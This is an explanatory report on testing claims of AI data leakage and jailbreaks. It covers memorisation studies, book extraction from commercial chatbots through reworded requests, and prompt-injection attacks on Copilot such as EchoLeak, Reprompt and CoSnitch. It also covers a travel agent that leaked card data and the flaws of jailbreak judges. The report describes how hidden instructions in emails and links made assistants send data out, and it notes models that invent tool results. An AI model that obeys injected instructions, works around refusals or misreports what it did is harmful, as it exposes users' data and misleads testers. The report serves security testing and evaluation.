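In one set of runs, Makhlouf and colleagues asked a model with 1.3 billion parameters to continue prompts such as a request to email someone. On average it wrote 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were in the Enron data, and 939 that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 were. A tester who counted every such string as a leak would have reported about 60 times as many leaks as the Enron data confirmed. The true multiple is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers checked only Enron details and the model had also learned from other sources.

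Stricter format checks don't help much. Payment card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the others. For any first fifteen digits, only one of the ten possible final digits is correct, so one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes the check.

For US Social Security numbers, even a match with a real number is weak evidence. The rules exclude some combinations, such as a first group of 000, 666 or anything from 900 up, which leaves

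898 × 99 × 9,999 ≈ 889 million possible numbers.

The Social Security Administration says it has issued more than 450 million Social Security numbers. A random number in a valid format therefore has about an even chance of having been issued to someone.

A correct guess is much less likely if the model also names the holder. The chance that a random valid number belongs to one particular person is about 1 in 889 million. (A guess is more likely to be right for numbers issued before 2011, whose first three digits depended on where the person applied.) The tester needs to check that the number belongs to the named person, because confirming only that both exist is very little evidence that the data came from the training set.

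*Model Inversion Attacks on Llama 3* (2025) describes prompting a small Llama model with phrases such as "my email id:" and searching Google for the output. It reports that a LinkedIn address in one output led to a real person, and that a bank named in another exists and has the stated P.O. box. But a LinkedIn address built from a common first name will often lead to someone, and a bank's postal address is public. Neither check shows that the email address or phone number in the output belonged to the person found.

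### Details that the prompt gives away

A model can also link a person to the correct data by guessing. Many employers build email addresses from staff names, so a model that has learned the convention can work out an address it has never seen.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

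cue = length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share ÷ length of the answer

Suppose the prompt includes a fax number, 202-555-0142, and the correct phone number is 202-555-0143. The first nine of the ten digits match, so the cue is 0.9 on this simple version of the measure, and the model has to supply one digit.

The researchers tested three open multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the text that preceded each record in training, the largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average cue was 0.90 for correct email addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers kept only prompts with cues below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero.

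The models were also given names and other details and asked for the missing email address or phone number. About 80% of the email addresses they got right were at Gmail, and most of them closely followed the person's name. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and in every case the email address in the prompt contained the digits.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the leakage of personal data. They are right about tests that supply a name or half a number, but not about every model and every record. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-J with a blank email header that contained no names or digits, and it still produced 374 real Enron addresses per run. Repetition may explain much of the difference, since the most frequent fifth of Enron addresses accounted for 83% of those recovered.

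Some of those 374 addresses may be guesses too. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce a real address by following the pattern first.last@enron.com. They count it as a leak anyway because it exposes a real person's contact detail. That is reasonable from the person's point of view, but it leaves open whether the model memorised anything. They could narrow the question by counting how many addresses in the same pattern the model produced for people who never worked at Enron.

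Phone numbers are harder to guess, but not always as hard as their length suggests. A company's numbers often share their first six digits, which leaves 10,000 possibilities. If a company used 2,000 of those, a model that had learned only the first six digits and guessed the rest would produce a real number one time in five, but it would rarely produce the right number for a named employee.

### Matching long passages

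A model is much less likely to reproduce a long passage by luck than a short one. If it had a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would get 50 in a row right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Researchers therefore look for long exact matches between a model's output and its training data or, if they can't get the training data, a large copy of the web.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether text generated by GPT-2 was copied from its training data. They generated text in three ways and ranked each set in six ways, mostly looking for passages to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability compared with another measure, such as a second model's probability. They selected 1,800 candidates, 100 from each of the 18 combinations. They then searched for the passages online and confirmed the matches with GPT-2's creators, who had the training data. More than 600 were exact copies,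 including one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. About two thirds of the candidates were not confirmed as copies, even though the researchers had picked them as the most likely to be copied.

Extracting training data from ChatGPT was harder because OpenAI had trained it to converse, not simply to continue a text. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tried ordinary prompts in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, only 0.02% of the tokens in its answers belonged to long copied passages. They then used the repeated-word trick that Unit 42 later found still worked on one product. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), this attack produced training data 150 times more often than normal use did.

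Nasr and colleagues spent $200 to extract more than 10,000 different passages from ChatGPT, including personal details of dozens of people. They had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they indexed 9 terabytes of text from four public training collections and looked for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. A match made it very unlikely that ChatGPT had invented the passage. Passages without a match could still have come from the training data, since OpenAI may have used text that the index lacked.

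A long match is not enough to show memorisation if the text is predictable. Some of the recovered passages were sequences of dates, which a model could continue indefinitely without having memorised any particular page. The researchers therefore also require a passage to have high entropy, meaning that its words are hard to predict from one another. For a short detail such as a phone number, the surrounding text can provide further evidence. If the number appears in a long email signature that matches word for word, a guess is no longer a serious explanation.

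### Planting canaries and measuring exposure

Developers can test for memorisation more precisely, because they control what goes into the training data. They can plant a canary, such as the sentence "The access code is 483920", where the six digits are random. Nobody can guess the code from the rest of the sentence. (The same idea works for documents that a connected assistant reads.)

After training, the developer asks how probable the model rates that sentence compared with the same sentence containing every other possible code. Carlini, Liu and colleagues turned the answer into a score in *The Secret Sharer* (2019):

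exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The most probable candidate has rank 1. Six digits give 1,000,000 candidates, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.93.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.93 − 0 = 19.93 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 19.93 − 9.97 = 9.97 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 19.93 − 18.93 = 1.00 | 1 in 2 |

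Each extra point halves the chance of scoring that high by luck. The score can also reveal partial memorisation that an ordinary conversation would miss. If the true code ranks 1,000th, the model may never print it, but an attacker who could see the model's probabilities would need to try only 1,000 codes instead of a million.

The Enron results suggest planting some canaries once and others dozens of times, because a canary that appears once gives little evidence of whether the model memorized a record that recurs in every email. Outsiders can rarely use this test on a commercial chatbot, because they can't add to its training data and usually can't see the probabilities it assigns to whole sentences.

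### Comparing with something the model never saw

The most direct way to rule out a guess is to train a second model on the same data with the record removed, then give both models the same prompt. If the second model also produces the record, the first model's output is not evidence of memorisation. Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers usually use one model and vary the record instead.

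Luo and colleagues compared personal details from the training data with details the models had never seen. When the prompt gave strong cues, the models could complete the unseen details too, and the probabilities they assigned rose with the cues similarly for both groups. Such a comparison is fair only if both groups are equally easy to guess. A test for memorised staff addresses, for example, should compare them with the addresses of unseen people who have similar names and work at the same company.

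Statistical shortcuts don't yet replace this work. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods that use a model's probabilities to judge whether a given record was in its training data. The methods scored between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.50 is chance.

### Extracting books from commercial chatbots

Recent studies of commercial models have mostly used books, which are long, distinctive and easy to check. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025, all of which their developers have since succeeded with newer ones. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers resubmitted randomly altered versions of the request until one got through. These are their best single runs on the first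 Harry Potter book:

| Model | Attempts to get past the refusal | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, although the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised.

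To exclude text the model had made up, Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters, setting and events, and a reader who half remembered the novel could easily have taken it for the original, but it had no matching passage long enough to count.

A novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, served as a negative control. Every model failed to continue its opening, but all four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a widely used training collection. Failure to extract a text is therefore poor evidence that a developer didn't train on it.

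*RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated process that includes a step for getting past refusals. One program summarises each scene of a book, and the model under test tries to write the original passage from the summary and the first sentence. If the model refuses, another program rewords the request to try to get past the refusal. If it answers, a third program compares the attempt with the book and describes what is missing or wrong, without quoting the correct text, and the model tries again up to five times.

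Duarte and colleagues measured each step's contribution with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that was so high for a reversed calendar instruction. On copyrighted books, the average across four models was 0.258 with summaries alone. It rose to 0.366 when they added the refusal bypass and to 0.460 when they also added feedback. A safety-filter bypass and the recovery of real training text happen together here, and the increase from 0.258 to 0.366 shows how much of the recovery depended on the bypass.

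The program that gives the model feedback has the book's text, so it might pass the wording to the model. To test this, the researchers ran the same process on five books published after the models' training cutoffs. They counted a 40-token passage as extracted if it had at most five mismatches, and found no more than one such passage per book and model. Claude 3.7 produced about 3,000 from the first Harry Potter book. If the feedback alone were enough to reconstruct a passage, it should have worked on the new books too.

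That control can't rule out a mixture of hints and partial memory, so the researchers had another model judge how revealing the hints were. It flagged 6.2% of the summaries and 4.0% of the feedback as too detailed. This is modest evidence because it relies on one model's judgement of another's hints, but even if the figures were much higher, overly detailed hints would not explain most of the 3,000 passages.

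Duarte and colleagues also found that a successful bypass doesn't guarantee that the model will output memorised text. Their rewritten requests got past more than 75% of the refusals on every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Gemini's scores stayed low. They attribute this to separate filters that block copied text after the model has written it. Ahmed and colleagues ran into such a filter on Gemini, but recovered most of a Harry Potter book after changing the settings and the request. A low extraction rate can therefore depend as much on how the test was run as on the model.

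### Published text and private data

All the books in these studies were already public, so reproducing them may infringe copyright but reveals no secret. The studies show that commercial models have memorised long passages and that a refusal may be the only thing stopping a user from extracting them. Whether those models also hold private records depends on what their developers trained them on. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Gmail's autocomplete, which Google trained on users' private messages. Extracting a distinctive sentence from that model would clearly breach confidentiality.

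Personal details from public web pages are a borderline case. The person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced had shared them online as a contact for a software project, so they were not secret. Carlini and colleagues still count the reproduction as a privacy violation. They rely on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a use of information is acceptable depends on the setting in which someone shared it. A developer who posts a phone number for bug reports hasn't agreed to have a chatbot give it to a stranger who asks about something else.

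The objection that the stranger could have found the number with a search engine is fair for one fact on one page. It is weaker when the facts are scattered, because someone would have to know where to look and then combine them. A chatbot that gives a person's employer, home address and daily running route in one answer saves a stalker that work, even if each fact was public. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record even though much of the information was publicly available elsewhere. Even after taking down a web page, a person can't remove its text from a model that has memorised it.

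Combining facts also creates errors. Nasr and colleagues saw ChatGPT merge two memorised texts, in their example two software licences, into one. If a model does the same with two people's details, the profile may be false even though every item in it is real, so a tester needs to check each link between items separately.

A tester who extracts public details should report them as public, since vendors may treat them differently from confidential records. A web index can confirm only what is already on the web, so a match there counts against the claim that the data was private. Evidence that a model disclosed private training data can come from the developer, who can search that data, or from the person concerned, who can recognise an unpublished detail. That person should first check that nobody typed the detail into the chat or saved it in the account.

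## Did a connected assistant give data to someone not entitled to it?

Companies connect assistants to their employees' email, files and databases, and some assistants also store information about each user across conversations. The owner of this data can usually confirm that leaked text is real, but finding out whether the recipient was entitled to it takes more work.

A tester has to show that the data was real and that it reached someone who had no right to it. An employee who gets an assistant to quote a contract from their own folder has not shown a leak or an escalation (gaining access beyond what one is allowed).

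The answer often depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files that its user can read, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*. Other assistants reach a database through a single account that can open every record, so something else has to check which customer is asking. If nothing does, a customer may get another customer's record just by asking for it.

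Even an assistant that uses the employee's own permissions can find a payroll file that somebody shared with the whole company by mistake. The employee is not entitled to read it but could have opened it without the assistant, so the company needs to correct the file's sharing settings.

### The two-account test

The tester sets up two accounts so that no real user's data is at risk. Account A holds the secret, and the tester acts as the attacker from account B.

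1. Put a canary in a file, email or saved memory that only A can open. Twelve random letters and digits are enough, because 36 possible characters in each position give 36¹² ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸ combinations.
2. Sign in as B in a separate browser and try to open the item without the assistant. The product should refuse.
3. Attack without using the canary. One way is to ask the assistant for the item as B. The other is to send A an email or document containing instructions for the assistant, then sign in as A and use the assistant for ordinary work. The attack may describe its target, for instance as the reference code in the March budget, but it must not contain the code.
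4. Look for the canary somewhere B can read it, such as B's chat, B's mailbox or the log of a web server that B controls. If the canary shows up only in A's chat, the assistant has merely read A's file for A.
5. Remove the canary and run the attack again. Then plant a different canary and run it a third time.
6. Check the server or tool logs to see which item the assistant opened, when, and under whose account. An outside tester usually has to ask the vendor for these.

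| Other explanation | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|
| The model invented the text | B receives the exact canary, and receives no canary after the tester removes it |
| The text came from a cached copy | B receives the new canary after the tester replaces the old one |
| B already had permission | The product refuses when B tries to open the item directly, and the access settings agree |
| The tester supplied the text | The tester generated the canary after writing the attack, and none of B's messages or files contains it |

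If the assistant still returns the old canary after the tester has deleted it, the assistant is probably reading a stored copy, perhaps in a search index. That is still a disclosure if B had no right to the copy, but deleting the original file won't stop it. The copy may also be in B's chat history from the previous run, which is a reason to use a fresh B account for each run.

Models sometimes garble random strings, so B may receive a canary with one or two wrong characters. This is still strong evidence, because the chance of getting at least ten of the twelve characters right by luck is about 1 in 58 trillion.

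A request to B's web server is much weaker evidence unless it contains the canary. Email scanners and link previews open web addresses automatically, whether or not any data has leaked. The network address that the request came from may not help either. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the request could reach the attacker from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's own address, according to Reddy and Gujral.

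Before concluding from a failed attack that the permission boundary held, the tester should ask for the canary as A. If the assistant can't find it even then, the attack would have failed whether or not the boundary worked.

### Invented tool use

A model can describe actions that no tool carried out. If a user asks it to list the files on its server, it may invent a directory listing with plausible names, dates and sizes, because its training text contains many such listings. It can also report the results of a database query that never ran. These answers can mislead a tester into believing that an attack reached a company's internal systems.

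The most direct check is the log of tool calls. If the log covers every tool and has no entry at the relevant time, the model made up the listing. The log has to come from the software that runs the tools, because the model can write that it ran a query when it didn't.

A tester without access to the logs can ask for a value that the model could get only from the tool. If the tool reads files, the value can be a random number in a file. If the tool runs code, the value can be a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string that a program calculates from a text. Changing one character of the text changes the hash completely. The tester makes up a random text, asks the assistant to calculate its hash by running code, and calculates it again on another computer. A model is extremely unlikely to produce the right hash without running the calculation, so a match shows that code ran somewhere, but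 not what else that code could reach.

The third method is a callback, in which the tester tells the tool to contact a unique web address and watches the server at that address for a request. A link preview in the chat window can also send a request, so the tester can rule this out by putting the address in a file that only the tool will read. If no request arrives, the result is ambiguous because the tool may have run on a network that blocks outgoing traffic.

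CoSnitch, another Copilot flaw, shows why a model's description of its own system needs this kind of check. In *CoSnitch* (2026), the data-security company Varonis describes how its researchers asked Copilot whether a web link could make it run a prompt without the user pressing Enter. Copilot answered no. When the researchers pressed for reasons, it named an undocumented link setting that had once done this and listed protections that it said now disabled the setting. The researchers built a link with that setting, and the prompt ran.

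Copilot was therefore right about the setting and wrong about the protections. Varonis presents the conversation as the assistant informing on itself, but it was only a lead. The setting's name is conventional for that kind of feature, so Copilot might have guessed it. If the link had done nothing, Copilot would have given an impressive description of a flaw that didn't exist.

### Running code in a sandbox

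Many assistants are designed to run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no access to the vendor's other systems or to other users' data. A user who gets an assistant to run system commands there may see genuine output without having found a flaw. Administrator rights inside a sandbox usually apply only inside it, and a list of its files may contain only standard software and the user's own uploads. One finding in a dispute between the researcher John Russell and Microsoft concerned commands run in such a sandbox.

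In an escape, by contrast, the code reads or changes something outside the sandbox. The two-account test works here too. A's code saves a canary in A's sandbox, and B's code looks for it. If B's code finds it, the sandboxes aren't properly separated.

If a sandbox is supposed to have no internet access, a callback from it shows that this restriction has failed. That is a real finding even if the request carries no data, but it is a disclosure only if the request carries out someone else's protected data. An access key left in the sandbox could also provide a way out, but it could just as well be a dummy or work only within that sandbox, so the vendor has to confirm what it opens.

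### EchoLeak, Reprompt and CoSnitch

Researchers have published three attacks that made Microsoft's Copilot assistants send data to an outside server. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for attacks like these: the system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker, and has a way to send data out.

In a talk on attacking Copilot at the Black Hat security conference, Bargury (2024) gave a slightly different list: a way in, a jailbreak and a way out. He uses "jailbreak" to mean taking control of the assistant's instructions, which is prompt injection.

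| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot, for companies | Copilot Personal | Copilot Personal |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot a work question after the attacker's email arrived | Click a link | Click a link, having already connected an email account if email was the target |
| Data in the demonstration | Unspecified, but no customer's, according to Microsoft | A phrase the researchers wrote into their request | Email from an inbox connected to Copilot for the test |
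| Safeguards bypassed | Screening for injected instructions, a link filter and a limit on where images could load from | Checks on outgoing web requests | The need for the user to submit the prompt |
| Reported to Microsoft | January 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Fixed | May 2025 | January 2026 | August 2026 |

#### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws. The team's account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), describes an attacker outside a company who cannot use the company's Copilot and can only email an employee.

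The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search may retrieve the email along with internal documents. If it does, Copilot follows the instructions and writes the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The chat window loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server as part of the address.

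Aim Labs had to get past a safeguard at almost every step. The email's wording evaded a classifier that screened for injected instructions, and an unusual link format bypassed a filter that removed outside links. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. They also told Copilot not to cite the email, which kept the victim from seeing where the answer came from. Because these safeguards controlled instructions and the movement of data, not forbidden subjects, the disclosure depended on several bypasses but not on a jailbreak.

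EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the employee did not have to click a link or even open the email. The employee did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans emails in the background and would follow the hidden instructions in them. Ravia writes more specifically that the employee's question had to lead Copilot to the email. To make this more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many workplace topics, such as leave and new staff induction. Ravia says that questions on various topics retrieved it, but doesn't say how often, so it is hard to judge how long a real attacker would have waited.

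Ravia also specifies that the attack could reach anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the files Copilot had fetched and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name. This data could be very sensitive, but it doesn't include everything the employee can open. A canary in a file unrelated to the employee's question would show whether the attack could reach further.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but there is no known victim. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw outside the research, and it told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Reddy and Gujral based their technical analysis on Aim Labs' account and don't report repeating the attack, so their paper adds little independent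 evidence that it worked.

Microsoft's response is better confirmation, because the company could inspect its own systems and had strong reason to reject a false report. It tried a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and then repaired the service without customers having to do anything. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and lists the attack as needing no user interaction, evidently because ordinary use of Copilot doesn't count as interaction.

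#### Reprompt

The attack in Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) began with a link to Microsoft's own Copilot website. When a logged-in user clicked it, Copilot ran a prompt the attacker had put in the link. The prompt told Copilot to contact the attacker's server, which could then send further instructions, so inspecting the original link would not reveal everything the attacker took.

Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before opening it. The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the request as a harmless puzzle. To get past the second, they asked Copilot to open an address containing "HELLOWORLD1234!" and to do it twice. Copilot removed the phrase on the first attempt but sent it on the second.

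This is a good test of the safeguard because the same phrase was blocked once and then got through. But the researchers had put the phrase in the request themselves, so its arrival showed only that data could leave, not that Copilot had taken anything from the user's account. Even in a private file, the phrase would make a poor canary, since "hello world" is a stock example in programming.

Varonis says the attack could also collect the user's name, location and a summary of the last conversation. Each needs its own check, because a website can estimate a visitor's city from the network address, and a model can invent a conversation summary. A tester could plant a random code in an earlier conversation under account A, then use a link that asks for the code without containing it. If B's server receives the code, the tester knows both where the data came from and who received it.

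Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, according to The Next Web, and Microsoft confirmed the fix the following January. Varonis describes the attack as bypassing "enterprise security controls entirely", but adds that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, was not affected. Both statements can be true if an employee uses Copilot Personal on a work computer, but the attack did not give outsiders access to a company's own Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), a later Varonis report, describes a one-click attack on the company version that could steal emails, meeting details and login codes. A product that Reprompt didn't affect could evidently still be vulnerable to a similar attack.

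#### CoSnitch

CoSnitch also began with a link, but this one used the undocumented setting that Copilot had mentioned. The attacker's prompt ran as soon as the page loaded, with whatever access the user had given Copilot to Gmail, online storage or a calendar. In one test, the prompt told Copilot to find the sender of the latest email, add the sender's email address to a URL and summarise the page at that URL. When Copilot opened the page, it sent the email address to the researchers' server.

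These tests are better evidence of disclosure than Reprompt's test phrase, because the information was in the inbox and not in the link. Varonis also publishes a request from Copilot to an outside server. The encoded part of the request decodes to a short email containing a password, with a string of symbols and letters. Varonis doesn't describe a run with the email removed, but a model is unlikely to have invented that string.

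As Varonis points out, Gmail worked correctly. Copilot read an inbox that the user had allowed it to read, but the user had not agreed to let the sender of a link decide what Copilot looked for and where it sent the results. The main safeguard that failed was the requirement that a person submit the prompt, so this was again a disclosure without a jailbreak.

Varonis found a separate weakness in Copilot's memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden text, the text could add a lasting instruction to Copilot's memory for that user, and the instruction would remain after a password change. Adding an instruction doesn't disclose data by itself, so to prove a leak, a tester would have to show that the instruction later caused Copilot to send out data.

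Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* rates the flaw critical and scores it 8.8. It says nobody had exploited the flaw and users don't need to take any action. It credits a Microsoft employee and an outside researcher as well as Lior Adar of Varonis, so the evidence may not rest on one team. The score is based partly on a high impact on availability, meaning an attack could seriously disrupt the service, but Varonis' report doesn't show Copilot becoming unavailable.

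Varonis says CoSnitch takes data "from enterprises", but United Nations University says it affected only Copilot Personal. Company data could still have been at risk if employees had connected work accounts to their personal Copilot. Each company would have to check whether its employees had done this.

### Tenable's travel agent

Microsoft ran all three of the services above, so it could fix each one for every user at once. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes an AI travel agent that the testers built themselves. Tenable built the agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets people with no programming experience create agents and connect them to company data. The testers gave it a file of fake customers with fake credit card details and, according to SecurityBrief US, told it to verify a customer's identity before sharing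 any information.

They then asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned the card details for all three. Tenable had given it an action that fetches one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit users to a single booking, but the agent ran the action three times. Even a strict limit of one booking would not have solved the problem, because nothing in the system checked whose booking it was. The flaw resembles the one in Meta AI, where changing a number brought up another user's conversation.

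The leak needed no prompt injection, and Tenable calls the request "just a straightforward prompt". The researchers had earlier used an injection to make the agent list its actions, and they could check that list because they had set up the actions themselves. A similar list from somebody else's agent could be made up.

The agent also let a customer change the price of a trip to $0, because its permission to update bookings covered the price as well as the dates. The change would have lost the company money without disclosing any data.

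The demonstration exposed only fake card details, but they are a reasonable substitute because the agent's tool would have fetched a real card number in the same way. It shows that an instruction to verify identity is not a permission boundary when the agent can open every record. The demonstration would have been stronger if it had also included a request for a nonexistent reservation number, to see whether the agent would invent a customer.

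Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* describes the result as a "critical vulnerability" in the Copilot Studio platform, which is more than Tenable showed. Tenable chose to store card details with the bookings and to give the agent access to all of them. Tenable recommends dividing up sensitive data and narrowing the agent's permissions, so the builder could have prevented the leak without waiting for Microsoft. A platform flaw would be more like one company's agent reading another company's files, or an access control that fails when a builder has set it correctly.

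Microsoft may still bear some responsibility. Copilot Studio makes it easy for employees without security training to connect an agent to customer records, and they may assume that written instructions will protect the data. If many make that mistake, the product's design is a serious problem. Finding out how common it is would take a survey of agents in real use, not one agent that Tenable built.

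A company can test its own agent with two customer accounts, A and B, each with a canary in its booking. If B can obtain A's canary, the agent leaks. If the software identifies the customer from the login and gives the agent only that customer's records, B should fail no matter how B words the request.

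## When is a bypass serious though no data is lost?

Tenable's travel agent gave away card details without a jailbreak, but a jailbreak can also be serious when it discloses nobody's data. Any harm then comes from what a person can do with the answer, so access permissions and customer records don't help in judging how serious it is.

A bypass often yields very little. Someone who gets a chatbot to swear, or to explain how a door lock works, gets something they could have found with a quick search. The operator may be embarrassed, but nobody else is worse off. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks in its advisory as low in severity on their own, which is fair for answers like these.

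A bypass is serious, even with no data lost, when it produces correct help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a hospital's network. The people at risk never used the chatbot, and they could far outnumber the customers in a leaked database. A would-be weapon maker also needs materials, equipment and practice, which is a good reason to doubt that one jailbroken chat leads to an attack. This reason is weaker for computer intrusion, where a model that can run tools also does some of the practical work.

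To judge how serious a bypass is, a tester has to check whether the model answered the request, whether the answer is correct and complete, whether it adds anything to what a search engine would return, and whether the same method works for many requests.

### Answers wrongly counted as successes

A model that stops refusing may still not do what the attacker asked. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers to jailbreaks into five groups: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. In one example, the attacker asks about physical assault and the model writes about online assault. Earlier automatic judges count this as a success because the text is harmful, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

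Liu and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from a standard collection, disguised them with five published jailbreak methods and sent them to four models. Five graduate students judged the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. Eight automatic judges, including the researchers' own, scored the same answers. The table shows some of the verdicts on the 200 answers that a small Llama 2 model gave to requests disguised with the ReNeLLM method.

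| Judge | Answers counted as successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| String matching (any answer without a stock refusal phrase) | 157 | 78.5% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 144 | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 | 106 | 53.0% |
| StrongREJECT, which scores refusal, specificity and convincingness | 31 | 15.5% |
| The graduate students | 31 | 15.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' judge | 28 | 14.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 5 | 2.5% |

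A report on these answers could accurately cite its judge for a success rate of either 78.5% or 2.5%. The models are old, but the problem is in how their answers were judged.

Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4-based judging overstates success by 27% on average, which is a difference in percentage points. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, GPT-4 counted an average of 38.6% of the answers as successes, about three and a half times the students' 11.1%.

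The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. On Llama 2, CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code and decryption tasks, scored higher than ReNeLLM under string matching (88.0% to 78.5%) but lower when the students judged the answers (9.5% to 15.5%). On Vicuna, another small model, 188 of the 200 answers to CodeChameleon contained no refusal phrase, and the students accepted four of them.

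Liu and colleagues' judge compares each answer with a reference that lists keywords and the main steps of a full answer. Its average came closest to the students', but two judges can have similar averages and still disagree about individual answers. StrongREJECT matched the students exactly in the table, yet its average over all the combinations was almost twice theirs. The students' verdicts are also limited, because students can easily see that an answer is off the subject but would be less likely to notice a wrong quantity in a chemical procedure.

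### Instructions that look right and are wrong

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic judges detect such errors. The study collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to appear helpful while getting things wrong. Nobody verified afterwards that every answer was wrong, but a judge that checks correctness should reject most of them. A language model asked for a verdict accepted 57.8%, or 57.1% when given web search. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5%.

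Wu and colleagues propose a stricter method, SEAV:

1. Split the answer into steps.
2. Look up each step on the web to see whether it is correct and relevant.
3. Work out which steps depend on others, and check that the answer puts them in a workable order.
4. Score the whole answer from 0 to 1 for how far someone could follow it, and count anything above 0.25 as a success.

SEAV still accepted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers. The figure fell to 18.2% when a different language model was the judge, which seems inconsistent with the abstract's description of the results as stable across the judges tested.

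The third step addresses a weakness of most of the other judges. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to guides and moved steps so that something necessary came too late. SEAV then rejected 61.0% of the guides it had accepted in their correct order, while StrongREJECT rejected 1.5%. The language model with web search did better, at 81.7%, but it had accepted only 60 of the correctly ordered guides, compared with SEAV's 136.

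The researchers then went back to answers that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks, keeping only those with a sequence of steps.

| Benchmark | Earlier successes | Still successes under SEAV | Reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |

In total, SEAV rejected 58 of 245 answers, or 24%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these are disagreements with the earlier labels, and nobody has established which labels are right. SEAV was lenient towards deliberately wrong answers, so it may have missed some failures. It may also have rejected correct steps that the web search couldn't confirm. On answers with human labels, it rejected only 2.6% of the real successes, but those answers came from JailbreakQR, the only benchmark where it reclassified nothing.

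Correct steps can also be too vague to follow. In a further check by Wu and colleagues, only 60.3% of the relevant answers had enough detail to act on, and instructions such as "tighten until secure" could pass SEAV's verification.

A model should refuse some requests outright, and any other response is a failure whether or not it is correct. Wu and colleagues include in this group requests for sexual material involving children, synthesis routes for biological or chemical weapons, and content that threatens identifiable people. Even a synthesis route that wouldn't work sensibly counts as a failure, because it shows that the safeguard let the request through, and a later model behind the same safeguard may produce a route that works.

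### Does a jailbreak make the model less capable?

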